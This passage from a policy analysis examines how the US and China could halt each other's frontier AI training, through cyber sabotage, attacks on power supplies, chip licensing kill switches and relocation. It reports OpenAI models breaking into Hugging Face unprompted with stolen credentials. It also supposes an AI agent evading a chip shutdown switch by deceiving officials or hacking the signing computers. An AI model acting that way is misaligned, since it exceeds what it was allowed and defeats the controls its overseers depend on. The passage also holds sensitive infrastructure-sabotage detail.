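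There is some evidence that such corruption is possible. *America’s Endangered AI* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) reported that University of Toronto researchers demonstrated an attack on Nvidia chips that would distort training calculations. The article found no evidence that anyone had exploited this weakness before the researchers identified it. A laboratory demonstration also does not show whether attackers could spoil a run on many thousands of chips without the developer noticing.

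Developers already look for corrupted calculations because chips sometimes produce them by accident. Google says in its Gemini 2.5 report that it repeated about 0.25 percent of training steps because it suspected an error, and that about 6 percent of these repeats revealed a hardware fault, or roughly 15 faulty steps in every 100,000. Deliberate corruption could be harder to catch if it affected the original calculation and the repeat in the same way, as fast16 was meant to do. A developer could guard against this by repeating some steps on an isolated system with different hardware and software.

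Developers also use smaller models to forecast how quickly a large one should improve, so an attack that does enough damage to ruin the large model will probably make its progress fall visibly short of the forecast. A much weaker attack may leave the model nearly as good as it would have been, since training already involves a good deal of randomness and small errors may cancel out.

Attackers would also struggle to test their sabotage in advance, which Stuxnet's creators were able to do. To learn how a given error would affect a frontier model, attackers might have to train a comparable model themselves, because a test on a small one could mislead them.

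Even successful sabotage could backfire. A state that fears its rival's lead might be content for the rival to end up with a flawed model. That outcome is less welcome to a state that fears losing control of AI, because its sabotage would have made a powerful system less predictable, and the rival might deploy the system without knowing it had been sabotaged.

### Will better AI help attackers or defenders?

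AI could shorten the long preparation that Stuxnet required. In 2025, Anthropic announced that Chinese operators had used its models against about 30 companies, agencies and other institutions, with little human involvement. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. CSIS says the models got onto the internet during a test of their hacking skills and combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws to reach their original goal. If agents can do this without orders, a state's hackers could presumably direct many of them at a rival's datacenters and find ways in much faster than they could on their own.

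Defenders can use the same skills to find flaws in their own systems, and they have the advantage that they can read all their own code. AI can also help them understand an attack. A SentinelOne researcher found fast16 in 2019 and spent years failing to decipher it before he and a colleague turned to AI. SentinelOne has since made the investigation into a test of whether AI models can do the whole analysis themselves.

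At present, AI may help attackers more than defenders. AI companies have put speed ahead of security, according to *America's Endangered AI*, and a flaw that AI finds in an hour may take weeks to fix across a large datacenter. This could change as a developer approaches a breakout, because it would have a better model than its rival and could use it to search for intruders before anyone else had access to it. A cyber threat might therefore be weakest against the project the rival most wanted to stop.

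### Why does a secret weapon make a poor standing threat?

Suppose Chinese hackers have a hidden way into the systems at New Carlisle. Beijing can use it to attack, but it deters Washington only if Washington knows about it. Lindsay and a fellow political scientist, Erik Gartzke, described this problem in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017). A government can show off its missiles because the enemy still can't stop them, but if it reveals how it would break into a network, the enemy can fix the weakness. They conclude that cyber operations, unlike nuclear weapons, are better used than threatened.

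If Beijing claimed without proof that it could stop New Carlisle, Washington might think it was bluffing. Proof would show Anthropic's engineers where to look, and even an unsupported claim might prompt a search that found the hackers.

Beijing could instead keep several ways in and sacrifice one as a demonstration. Whether this works depends on how long the others last. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five remain and the defender has a 5 percent chance each month of closing any one of them. After a year, each has a 54 percent chance of still being open, and the chance that at least one is open is 98 percent. If AI helped the defender raise its monthly chance to 20 percent, each would have only a 7 percent chance of lasting the year, and the chance that at least one survived would fall to about 30 percent. In the first deterrence example above, where a failed breakout left a state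 with nothing, deterrence required a better than 60 percent chance of a shutdown.

This calculation overstates the attacker's chances. It assumes that the defender finds each weakness separately, when one thorough security overhaul might close them all. An open route also doesn't guarantee that the attack will work or keep the site down for long.

Neither government would know the odds that a cyber operation would work. Beijing might not realize it had lost access, while Washington might believe it had removed intruders who were still there. Gartzke and Lindsay warn that such uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely in a crisis. A defender that found an intruder might also mistake sabotage of an AI project for the start of a war.

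States can advertise their general skill while giving away less by letting old operations become public. Langner suggests that Stuxnet's creators may have come to see some benefit in its discovery, since a country can't display cyber weapons at a military parade. The Chinese security company Antiy interpreted the fast16 disclosure similarly in *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*. Whatever the motive for publishing it, malware from 2005 shows its makers' skill without revealing how they would get into a datacenter today. But it gives a rival no particular reason to think that a training run at Horinger would fail next month.

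A state can also benefit when its rival discovers an intrusion. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Beijing supports, has had lasting access to American communications, energy, transportation and water systems. CSIS notes that analysts regard this as preparation for disrupting them in a crisis. American leaders now have to consider that possibility even though Beijing has made no explicit threat. But the discovery also gave the operators of those systems a reason to find and remove the hackers.

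The problem is less severe when a weakness is hard to fix. Engineers may need only days to repair a software flaw once they know about it, but they can't build another power plant that quickly. A state that wanted to threaten a rival's datacenters openly would therefore do better to threaten something that stays vulnerable after the threat, such as the electricity supply.

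## Could the electricity supply serve as the off switch?

The value of a threat to cut a datacenter's electricity depends on how long the power would stay off. A tripped power line may be back in service within the hour, while a large transformer can take years to replace. The threat's value also depends on whether the site uses the public grid, since some AI companies now run their own power plants.

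### From the grid to the chips

A large datacenter usually gets its power from a high-voltage transmission line. Transformers in a substation at or near the site lower the voltage, switchgear distributes the current among the buildings, and power supplies in the racks convert it into the form the chips use. The cooling equipment needs electricity too, so backup power for the chips alone would not keep a site running for long.

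Most operators put an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the grid and the racks. It switches to batteries as soon as the grid voltage drops. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, explains in its *Incident Review* that the batteries last just long enough to ride out a brief disturbance or start a backup generator. Some sites instead use a flywheel, which supplies power until a diesel engine takes over.

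Diesel generators can run as long as they have fuel, but a frontier site would need a lot of it. A large generator burns roughly 70 gallons for each megawatt-hour. Running a 500 MW site for a day would take about 840,000 gallons, or more than 90 tanker loads of 9,000 gallons each. Backup generators can therefore cover an outage of hours fairly easily, but keeping them fueled for several weeks would be a serious problem.

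Datacenters can switch to on-site backup when the grid is disturbed, as they did in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026, after a mechanical failure put a 230-kilovolt line out of service. About 3,800 MW of demand moved to backup, the largest such event in the history of PJM, which runs the grid there and in a dozen other states. After a similar fault in July 2024, NERC found that about 1,260 MW of datacenter demand stayed off the grid for hours. Neither account mentions computers losing power, so a short blackout may not affect a training run at a site with working backup.

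### A grid-fed site and a self-powered one

Microsoft's Fairwater datacenter near Atlanta lacks much of this protection. It had about 636 MW for its computing hardware in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026), and probably trains models for OpenAI. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company chose the location for its reliable grid power, which let it leave out the UPS and on-site generation for its AI chips. Microsoft says this gives it 99.99 percent availability (about 53 minutes of downtime a year) for the price of 99.9 percent (nearly 9 hours).

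This is a reasonable choice for a company that worries about storms and equipment faults, because a training run can resume from its latest checkpoint. But the chips would stop if the grid supply failed.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis had no utility power in mid-May 2026. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counted about 59 gas turbines supplying it, totaling roughly 1.3 gigawatts. The turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and send their electricity into Tennessee, according to Scientific American. SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXSI, says it will remove all its temporary turbines by July 2027 as it brings a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant into service.

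Colossus 2 has no utility connection, so a blackout in Memphis would not cut off its electricity. Losing one turbine would not matter much either, since each supplies about 22 MW on average. But the site depends on gas deliveries and a single complex of generators, and it could not fall back on the grid if either failed.

Other sites combine on-site generation with grid power. Epoch AI reports that Stargate Abilene was to start on its own gas-fired power and then connect to the grid as it grew. If either supply can run the whole site, an attacker has to disable both.

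### How long have attacks on power grids lasted?

The best-documented cyberattacks on a power grid took place in Ukraine. On December 23, 2015, hackers broke into three regional electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Staff restored it by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand. The hackers also damaged some of the companies' control systems, and two months later the US government reported that the companies were still operating under constraints.

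On December 17, 2016, malware shut down a transmission substation near Kyiv, cutting off about a fifth of the city's electricity for just over an hour. Dragos, an industrial security company, later concluded that the attackers had also tried and failed to cause lasting physical damage. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of cyberattacks that included this blackout and an earlier one in Ukraine.

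A more recent attack did not cause a blackout. On December 29, 2025, hackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Poland's national cybersecurity response team reported that the farms lost contact with grid operators but kept generating electricity, and that the heat stayed on.

A short blackout can still help an attacker who needs only a few hours. In January 2026, President Trump said, without explaining how, that American "expertise" had turned off most of the lights in Caracas during the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A government trying to stop a three-month training run would need to keep the power off for much longer than a raid takes.

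In February 2024, American agencies and several allies reported that Volt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking group with access to American infrastructure, had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. They judged with high confidence that the group was positioning itself on office networks so that it could move to the systems controlling physical equipment and disrupt them. Beijing denies involvement.

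The agencies did not say that Volt Typhoon had caused an outage, or how long an outage would last if it tried to cause one. Finding every intruder would also be difficult. According to Krejsa's *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, federal cybersecurity oversight covers only 10 to 20 percent of the US electricity system. Washington therefore has reason to take a Chinese threat to the grid seriously, but little reason, based on the public record, to expect a blackout lasting months.

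### When replacing equipment takes years

Destroying equipment such as large transformers could keep a site offline far longer than switching off its power, because manufacturers build these transformers to order and demand exceeds factory capacity. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* reports that average lead times rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024. In the firm's survey for the second quarter of 2025, quoted in POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power plants to the grid. By May 2026, PwC put the longest waits for high-capacity units at four years, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints as lead times extend* (2026).

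One broker told POWER magazine that there was no real shortage and that he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the drawings. He sells transformers, and the magazine noted that his claim was hard to verify. Even on his estimate, the wait at a site without a spare would last about as long as four consecutive 90-day training runs.

A government could probably restore power to an important AI project sooner than transformer lead times suggest. It could use a utility's spare transformer or take one intended for a less important customer. A large site may also have several transformers and lose only part of its supply. The wait would be much longer if an attacker destroyed many transformers at once, because the victims would all be competing for the same few spares.

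*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) suggests that sabotage on this scale could be very cheap. It describes a visit to an American AI datacenter with former special forces and intelligence personnel. One of the former soldiers estimated that an attack on a key component would cost less than $20,000. The datacenter's head of security thought that getting the site running again would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris put the cost of the attack at $20,000 to $30,000 and the site's value at $2 billion.

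These numbers are untested estimates from people who knew the site. The public version of the study does not name the component, so it may not be part of the power supply. Harris and Harris also call the weakness "easily fixed" and say that cheap additions to the site could block the least expensive versions of the attack. The study is public, so operators have had time to make those additions, though some may not have.

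Someone may have attempted this at least once. In TIME's report on the study, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo writes that Harris and Harris learned of an attack on a component at a similar datacenter. If the attack had succeeded, it would have kept the whole site offline for months. Perrigo does not identify the site or the attacker.

The table compares these cases using the 90-day training run from the section on cyber operations, assuming the site has no backup power or spare equipment.

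| Event | Time without power | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout like the one near Kyiv in 2016 | A little over an hour | About 0.1% of one run |
| Blackout like the longest in Ukraine in 2015 | 6 hours | About 0.3% of one run |
| Loss of the component in the 2025 study | 6 to 12 months | 2 to 4 whole runs |
| Loss of every main transformer, at the 2025 average wait | About 2.5 years | About 10 whole runs |

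Nothing in this table would suit a state that wanted only to pause a dangerous project for a month. To make a short blackout last that long, the state would have to repeat it many times or keep the site's operators from restoring power, and either would give the defender a chance to respond. Damage from destroying equipment would last far longer than a month, and the attacker could not undo it if the two governments reached an agreement.

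### How Texas can disconnect a datacenter

A grid operator can cut off a datacenter's power without breaking anything, and Texas has made being subject to such cutoffs a legal condition of connecting to its grid. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) addresses the risk that datacenters will use electricity that other customers need in an emergency. It has separate provisions for sites with backup generators and for new connections.

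One provision covers new or expanded sites of at least 75 MW that have enough backup generation to meet half their own demand. Regulators may lower the 75 MW threshold. During a grid emergency, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, can have the local utility order such a site to start its generators or reduce its demand, but only after ERCOT has used nearly all its market options.

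Another provision covers most customers that connect directly to the high-voltage network after 2025. Utilities must be able to reduce these customers' supply during "firm load shed," the deliberate blackouts that keep a grid from collapsing, and must install any equipment needed to do so before connecting them.

Texas applied the law to an AI datacenter in July 2026. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) describes the state regulator's order on a proposed 260 MW site that Google is helping to develop and that will share a wind farm's grid connection. In an emergency, the site must disconnect from the grid within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT and will receive no compensation. ERCOT should give at least an hour's notice when feasible. The companies objected that such a quick shutdown could damage servers and lose data, but the regulator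 treated this as a commercial risk they had accepted in return for a faster connection.

Regulators were still working on the rules for other large sites in 2026. They voted in March to publish a draft of the general connection standards for sites of 75 MW or more, according to *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026).

A 30-minute deadline would normally give a developer time to save a checkpoint, so a Texas disconnection is close to a reversible halt. But the law is meant to free electricity for other customers, and a site with generators can comply by switching to them and continue training its model. ERCOT can also act only in a grid emergency, so the law does not close the gap in government authority that Colgan and colleagues found.

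### Could Beijing share the control?

If Washington offered Beijing the right to stop a large datacenter in Texas, Congress or the state would have to allow disconnection for reasons unrelated to the grid. The rule would also have to cover generators and on-site power plants, or the datacenter could keep running without the grid. The owners would probably demand compensation, since they had not accepted this kind of disconnection in return for a grid connection.

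The two governments would then have to decide who operated the switch. If Beijing sent a request and ERCOT carried it out, the arrangement would be fairly safe for Texas, but Washington could tell ERCOT to refuse. If Beijing could send the command directly to the substation, Washington could not block it so easily. But China could use the switch during a dispute over Taiwan, and a hacker who stole China's credentials could use it at any time. Engineers would have to isolate the switch from every other control on the grid, because Washington would be unlikely to give a foreign state access to equipment that also served a hospital.

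Beijing would want proof that the switch worked. Besides watching the cooling fans by satellite, it could use electricity meters to check whether the site was still drawing power from the grid. Regular tests would give stronger evidence, but each one would interrupt the site's work.

Even a lawful shutdown could disrupt the grid if it covers many sites. In the Virginia accident, the sudden loss of so much demand caused large swings in voltage and frequency, and PJM needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within its limits. An agreement to halt several gigawatts of compute should therefore let operators reduce demand in stages.

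### How useful would the threat be?

An attack on the public grid would harm people who have nothing to do with AI. A winter storm in February 2021 left millions of Texans without power, many for days. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, though not all resulted from the blackouts. An attack that blacked out part of Georgia to stop Fairwater could kill people too, and Washington might retaliate more forcefully for those deaths than for a lost training run. Because Chinese leaders would know this, a threat to the whole grid would be less believable than a threat to one datacenter's connection.

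The United States is also more exposed than China. Collins and Bronk (2025) argue in *AI Geoeconomics* that China has an advantage in electricity because its grid is larger and has spare capacity, and because it can add power plants and transmission lines much faster than American utilities can. Spare capacity would not restore power to a site with a broken substation, but it could help a developer move its work to another datacenter. China also makes many of the parts that either country would need for repairs. Harris and Harris expect China to delay shipments of generators and transformers to the United States while supplying its own projects. The same damage could therefore stop an American site for longer than a Chinese one.

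If the United States and China agreed to disconnect datacenters from the grid, Beijing could probably do so at home more easily than Washington, since state-owned companies run China's grid and provincial authorities rationed electricity to factories during shortages in 2021. But Beijing could restore the power just as easily, so Washington would need to keep checking that the sites had stayed off.

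American developers are becoming less dependent on the grid. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, found that 12 suppliers had each won US datacenter orders for more than 400 megawatts of on-site gas generation, or at least 4.8 gigawatts in total. Developers are doing this mainly to get power sooner. Cleanview estimates that an AI datacenter can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so waiting a year for a grid connection could cost a one-gigawatt site more than $10 billion in revenue. Some developers may also choose remote sites where they can build their own plants.

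The shift may not last at every site. SemiAnalysis notes that on-site power often costs much more than grid power, which gives developers a reason to connect later, as Abilene planned to do. While a site stays off the grid, though, neither hackers inside the local utility nor a grid operator such as ERCOT can cut its power. A rival would have to disable the site's own power plant. That threat would be easier to believe than a threat to the grid, because nearby homes would keep their electricity.

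## Could a disable switch be built into the hardware and handed to the rival?

A switch built into the chips would work whatever their power source, so a developer could not evade it by building its own power plant. If the United States and China each let the other control such a switch, neither would need hackers or explosives to halt the other's training runs.

The closest existing designs come largely from export-control research, which aimed to let the US government disable chips smuggled abroad. Engineers could adapt these designs for a rival's use, but the rival would have to trust hardware that its opponent may have designed.

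### A signal to stop, or a permission that expires

If the chips at New Carlisle had a built-in disable switch, a coded command from Beijing might stop them within seconds. But American engineers control every cable into the building and could block the command. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that no stop signal is reliable, because a chip's owner decides what information reaches the chip.

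An operating license avoids this problem. The chips work only while their license is valid, so Beijing can stop them by declining to renew it. Blocking the cable would not help the Americans, because that would block the renewal too. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go.

### How an operating license works

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a version called offline licensing, as did the CNAS proposal from the same year. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out how to add it to existing chips by updating their firmware, the basic software that controls them. His design has five steps:

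1. Identity: each chip has a number that its owner cannot easily change, so nobody can use one license to unlock thousands of chips.
2. Signed permission: a regulator writes a short file that names the chip and the amount of use allowed, then signs it with a secret key. The chip uses a matching public key to check the signature, but nobody can use the public key to forge one.
3. Countdown: the chip records the license as used and subtracts from the allowance as it runs. Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.
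4. Renewal: the owner requests another license, which could be as simple as sending an email.
5. Lockout: when the allowance reaches zero and the chip has no unused license, it stops computing.

The chip does not need an internet connection, since someone can carry the license in on a storage device. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using such licenses as an international "pause button," with allowances measured in arithmetic operations instead of clock cycles.

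The lockout can also be partial. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that chips in the RAND scheme would drop to 1 percent of their performance. A training run with 30 days left would then take more than eight years to finish. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which Kulp co-wrote, allows for either a full shutdown or reduced capacity.

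Companies have sold similar products. According to NVIDIA, its virtual graphics processors run at full capacity for only 20 minutes if they cannot get a license. The RAND report pointed to Intel On Demand, which let customers pay to unlock features of a processor. *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Intel has since begun discontinuing it. These products show that licensing can work with paying customers, but a government determined to unlock its chips would try much harder to get around the restrictions.

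### Could a government break the lock on its own chips?

A firmware lock is vulnerable to someone who can tamper with the chip. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that controls everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret information inside and could permanently disable the chip. Ansari points out that a single guard processor is easier to protect physically, but an attacker would only need to defeat that processor to break the whole lock.

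*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small locks through the chip. Each lock blocks a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, when the license runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the locks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 locks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100.

Petrie designed these locks mainly to resist a secret, non-state project with perhaps $1 billion to spend. Under a mutual shutdown arrangement, they would have to resist a government with its own chip engineers and unlimited access to the chips. He also considers that case, but calls it the "ambitious" one. A hardware security expert quoted in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that researchers had broken every hardware security module they obtained.

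Ansari therefore thinks governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, even if it can't prevent it. IAEA inspectors similarly seal nuclear equipment, but a seal is useful only if someone checks it. A chip license between rivals would probably need inspectors too.

The hardware is also years away. In 2024, Petrie thought a firmware version could be ready within a year, since public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. In April 2026, Ansari still considered hardware off-switches plausible but said they lacked working prototypes. He cites an estimate that the more secure hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

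A newer design would slow chips down instead of stopping them. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) simulated restricting parts of an Nvidia A100 chip's memory system. Some restrictions cut performance by up to 80 percent in less than a thousandth of a second. At a fifth of normal speed, the last 30 days of a training run would take 150 days, so a government could delay the project without stopping it. But the simulation covered chips answering users' requests, not training a model. A command to slow down is also as easy to block as a command to stop, unless the chips slow down automatically when a license expires.

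### Adding the rival's signature

Engineers could give Beijing a switch by putting two public keys in every chip at New Carlisle, one for each government. If a license to run needed only one signature, the chips would stop only when both governments refused to sign. This would protect Washington from blackmail, but Washington could keep its chips running forever by signing alone. Requiring both signatures would let Beijing stop the chips by refusing to sign. Washington would get the same power over Horinger if the chips there followed the same rule.

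Ansari calls this kind of shared control speculative and knows of no prototype. He considers some questions open, including what should happen when a signer does not respond.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a state with a veto could threaten to let everyone's chips lock unless it got concessions. The danger is greatest if that state has secretly disabled the lock on its own chips. Suppose Chinese engineers found a way around the lock at Horinger, and Beijing then refused to sign for New Carlisle. The chips at Horinger could still be used for training while those at New Carlisle stood idle, and Washington could not retaliate by withholding its own signature.

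Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one that builds binding rules into the chips. If Washington caught China cheating under such an agreement, American developers could resume at once, without first unlocking their own chips. But Washington would have no way to stop the Chinese project except by threat or force.

A veto would be less dangerous if it covered only the chips that developers use for research. Aarne and Petrie describe a "baseline ruleset," a set of uses that would remain available after a license expired. These might include running models that both governments had already approved. Refusing to renew a license would then stop a training run at New Carlisle without taking down every chatbot and business program. They admit that this would be very hard to build into early versions.

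### How long should a license last?

A chip can't distinguish Beijing's refusal to renew its license from a broken cable, so any grace period for an accidental loss of contact also delays a deliberate shutdown. The table assumes that the chips replace their licenses every day.

| Length of license | Time from refusal to shutdown | Effect of a three-day communications failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Up to 1 day | The chips stop for 2 to 3 days |
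| 7 days | 6 to 7 days | None |
| 30 days | 29 to 30 days | None |

A 30-day license would not stop the three-week recursion in the earlier example, which would finish before the license expired. If a recursion took a year, waiting a month for the chips to stop would matter much less. A one-day license would stop even the three-week recursion, but a three-day communications failure could then halt a 90-day training run for about 3 percent of its time and interrupt every other service that used the same chips.

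Chips could instead collect a new license only when the old one expired. Refusing to renew 30-day licenses would then take 15 days on average to stop the chips. But even a brief communications failure on renewal day would stop them. Chips with different renewal dates would also stop at different times, and since the chips in a training run work in sync, losing a few could interrupt the whole run well before day 30.

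Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. The length could vary, because whoever signs a license also decides how much use it allows. Beijing could sign for a month at a time while relations were calm and for a day at a time if it became worried. The change to shorter licenses would also warn Washington before anything stopped.

An owner might try to delay a shutdown by saving up unused licenses. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue more. His later design makes hoarding harder, because each lock creates a random number and accepts only a license signed for that number.

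The allowance in that later design also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so even a short blackout would be dangerous. After an hour without electricity, every chip at New Carlisle would need Beijing's signature before it could restart.

### Switches for a whole site

The two governments could avoid redesigning the chips by putting the switch elsewhere in the datacenter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly argues for separate verification hardware, because improving the security of an AI chip can mean delaying or replacing the whole chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes installing special-purpose verification devices in datacenters, along with a jointly checked datacenter that can run tests without revealing either side's secrets. According to the paper, this is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. These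 devices would check what the chips were doing, but governments could install switches in a similar way.

The simplest disable switch would be a circuit breaker in a sealed cabinet that cuts the power unless it receives a signed renewal. It would work with any make of chip and could use ordinary electrical parts. But the owner could run a cable around it, so inspectors or cameras would have to watch the wiring as well as the seal.

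A network gateway would be more selective. If traffic between groups of chips had to pass through a device that Beijing could close, Beijing could split New Carlisle into clusters that were too small to train a frontier model efficiently but might still be able to answer customers' questions. Better methods of training over slow connections could make the gateway less effective. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, although frontier models are much larger.

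Resident inspectors could watch the switches and report tampering. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which offers a precedent, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. Chinese inspectors at New Carlisle could also keep a device for signing licenses by hand, so that a broken cable would not stop the chips. But American officials could expel the inspectors or seize the device, so Beijing would have to design it so that Washington could not get the key by seizing it.

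Finally, each country could put some of its compute where the other can physically reach it. If an American company trained a model at a site in China, Chinese officials could shut the site down without any special hardware. They could also keep the chips, so seizing a site with Horinger's computing capacity would give China a second Horinger. Encryption might protect the model from theft, but Petrie and colleagues noted in 2025 that Nvidia's version did not yet work across multiple chips. A neutral country could host the site instead, but both governments would have to trust the host.

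The options differ mainly in whom each side would have to trust.

| Switch | What it would stop | How the owner might defeat it | Main risk to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip license | Individual chips, wherever they are | Tampering with the chip or stealing a key | Hidden flaws in the chip |
| Sealed breaker | All or part of a site | Wiring around the cabinet | A sudden shutdown of every service |
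| Network gateway | Large training runs | Building another connection or using less network traffic | Spying on network traffic |
| Resident inspectors | Whatever their switches control | Expelling them or blocking their access | Spying by the inspectors |
| Compute in the rival's country | The site there | Moving the work elsewhere | Seizure of the chips and models |

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building datacenters far from population centers. This would make it easier for a rival to threaten a site without endangering a city, but it would not give the rival a disable switch. A switch also would not work on compute that a state had not declared.

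### Whose hardware would both sides trust?

American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so the US government would find it easier than the Chinese government to have a license mechanism added to them. The US government has much less influence over Huawei's Ascend chips. If China replaced its remaining Nvidia chips with domestic ones, a switch in Nvidia's products would apply mainly to the United States and its allies.

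Chinese officials are already suspicious of such features. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before companies export them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites analysts' estimates that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips had reached China through gray markets since October 2022. Hendrycks and colleagues also want firmware that can locate chips, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and small hostile states.

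On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits. The agency cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking features and American experts' claims that Nvidia could already locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the agency's announcement gave no technical evidence that they did. Still, the dispute shows how Beijing might react to an American offer of chips with a built-in switch.

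Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese government had told new datacenters receiving state money to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. If the report is right, an American-designed switch is least likely to be present at the sites the Chinese government controls most.

The United States has similar worries about Chinese equipment. In February 2026, Reuters reported that the Trump administration had shelved proposed limits on sales of Chinese equipment to US datacenters ahead of a planned meeting with Xi. That decision kept a trade dispute from getting worse, but it does not mean American security officials trust the equipment. They would be even more cautious about a Chinese device designed to disable American chips.

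Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways to build hardware that both sides could accept. Engineers from the two countries could design it together, publish the design and justify every choice. Or each chip could have two guard processors, one made by each side, and lock if their outputs differed. A hidden flaw in one processor would not be enough to bypass the lock, but a fault in either could stop the chip. They suggest the second processor might raise the cost of these protections from about 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent.

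Each side could also make the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have good reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie would not have each side make the other's guard processors, because a government could hide a flaw in them that let it restrict its rival's chips in unexpected ways.

Both governments would then have to check that factories followed the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie propose closely examining one in every 1,000 finished devices. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of examining at least one of them would be about 63 percent, rising to over 99 percent if 5,000 had been altered. But inspectors might not recognize the change, and a few altered chips might be enough to steal a model.

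### Who else could use the switch?

Someone who stole the key to a kill switch could shut down all the chips, while someone who stole the key to a licensing system could keep them running after the real authority had refused to renew their license. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which applies licensing to AI agents, concludes that whoever holds the trusted signing key holds the governing authority.

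If renewals required both countries' signatures, Washington would have a strong motive to steal Beijing's key. It would already have its own, so the theft would free every American chip that used that pair of keys from Beijing's control. Beijing might not find out until it refused a renewal and New Carlisle kept running.

Losing a key could be just as serious. Petrie would wire the public keys into the chips so that nobody could replace them. If someone destroyed every copy of Beijing's signing key, the American chips that needed it would stop working permanently. Backup copies would reduce that risk but increase the risk of theft. Petrie also recommends dividing control of each key among several parties, and using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a single theft or loss.

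Hackers might not need a key if they could break into the computers that use it. Suppose a million chips each had 1,000 of Petrie's locks, and every lock needed two licenses a day. The signing computers would have to produce two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second, too many for people to check individually. A criminal group or a third country that took those computers offline for longer than a license lasted could stop both countries' chips, and each government might blame the other. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers. Nvidia had a commercial reason to oppose the switches, but his concern applies to any switch that depends on a few central keys.

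An AI system could also interfere with the switch. Ma and Forzani treat an advanced AI agent as a possible insider threat because it may have broad access to the computers it runs on. Their design keeps the controls out of reach of software and assumes that the agent cannot alter the chip's circuits. A license adds some protection because the chips stop unless they keep receiving valid signatures. An agent acting against its developers might still get those signatures by deceiving officials or breaking into the signing computers. Governments could not dismiss this possibility, since OpenAI's models used stolen credentials in their attack on Hugging Face.

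Governments could require an official to approve each day's total before the computers signed anything. This would make an unusual request easier to block, but an official who approved nearly the same total every morning might eventually stop checking it carefully.

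## Could a state escape by hardening, dispersing or relocating its datacenters?

A state can try to protect its frontier compute from a rival's shutdown capability by hardening its datacenters against attack, dispersing them over many sites, hiding them, or moving them to an ally's territory or into orbit. There was little evidence of how well a datacenter would survive a military attack until 2026, when Iran struck several of Amazon's in the Gulf.

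### What the Gulf strikes did

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two datacenters in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone exploded near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, an industry body, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. A second site in Bahrain was damaged in April, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted Bahrain because AWS runs US military work there. AWS declined to comment on the claim.

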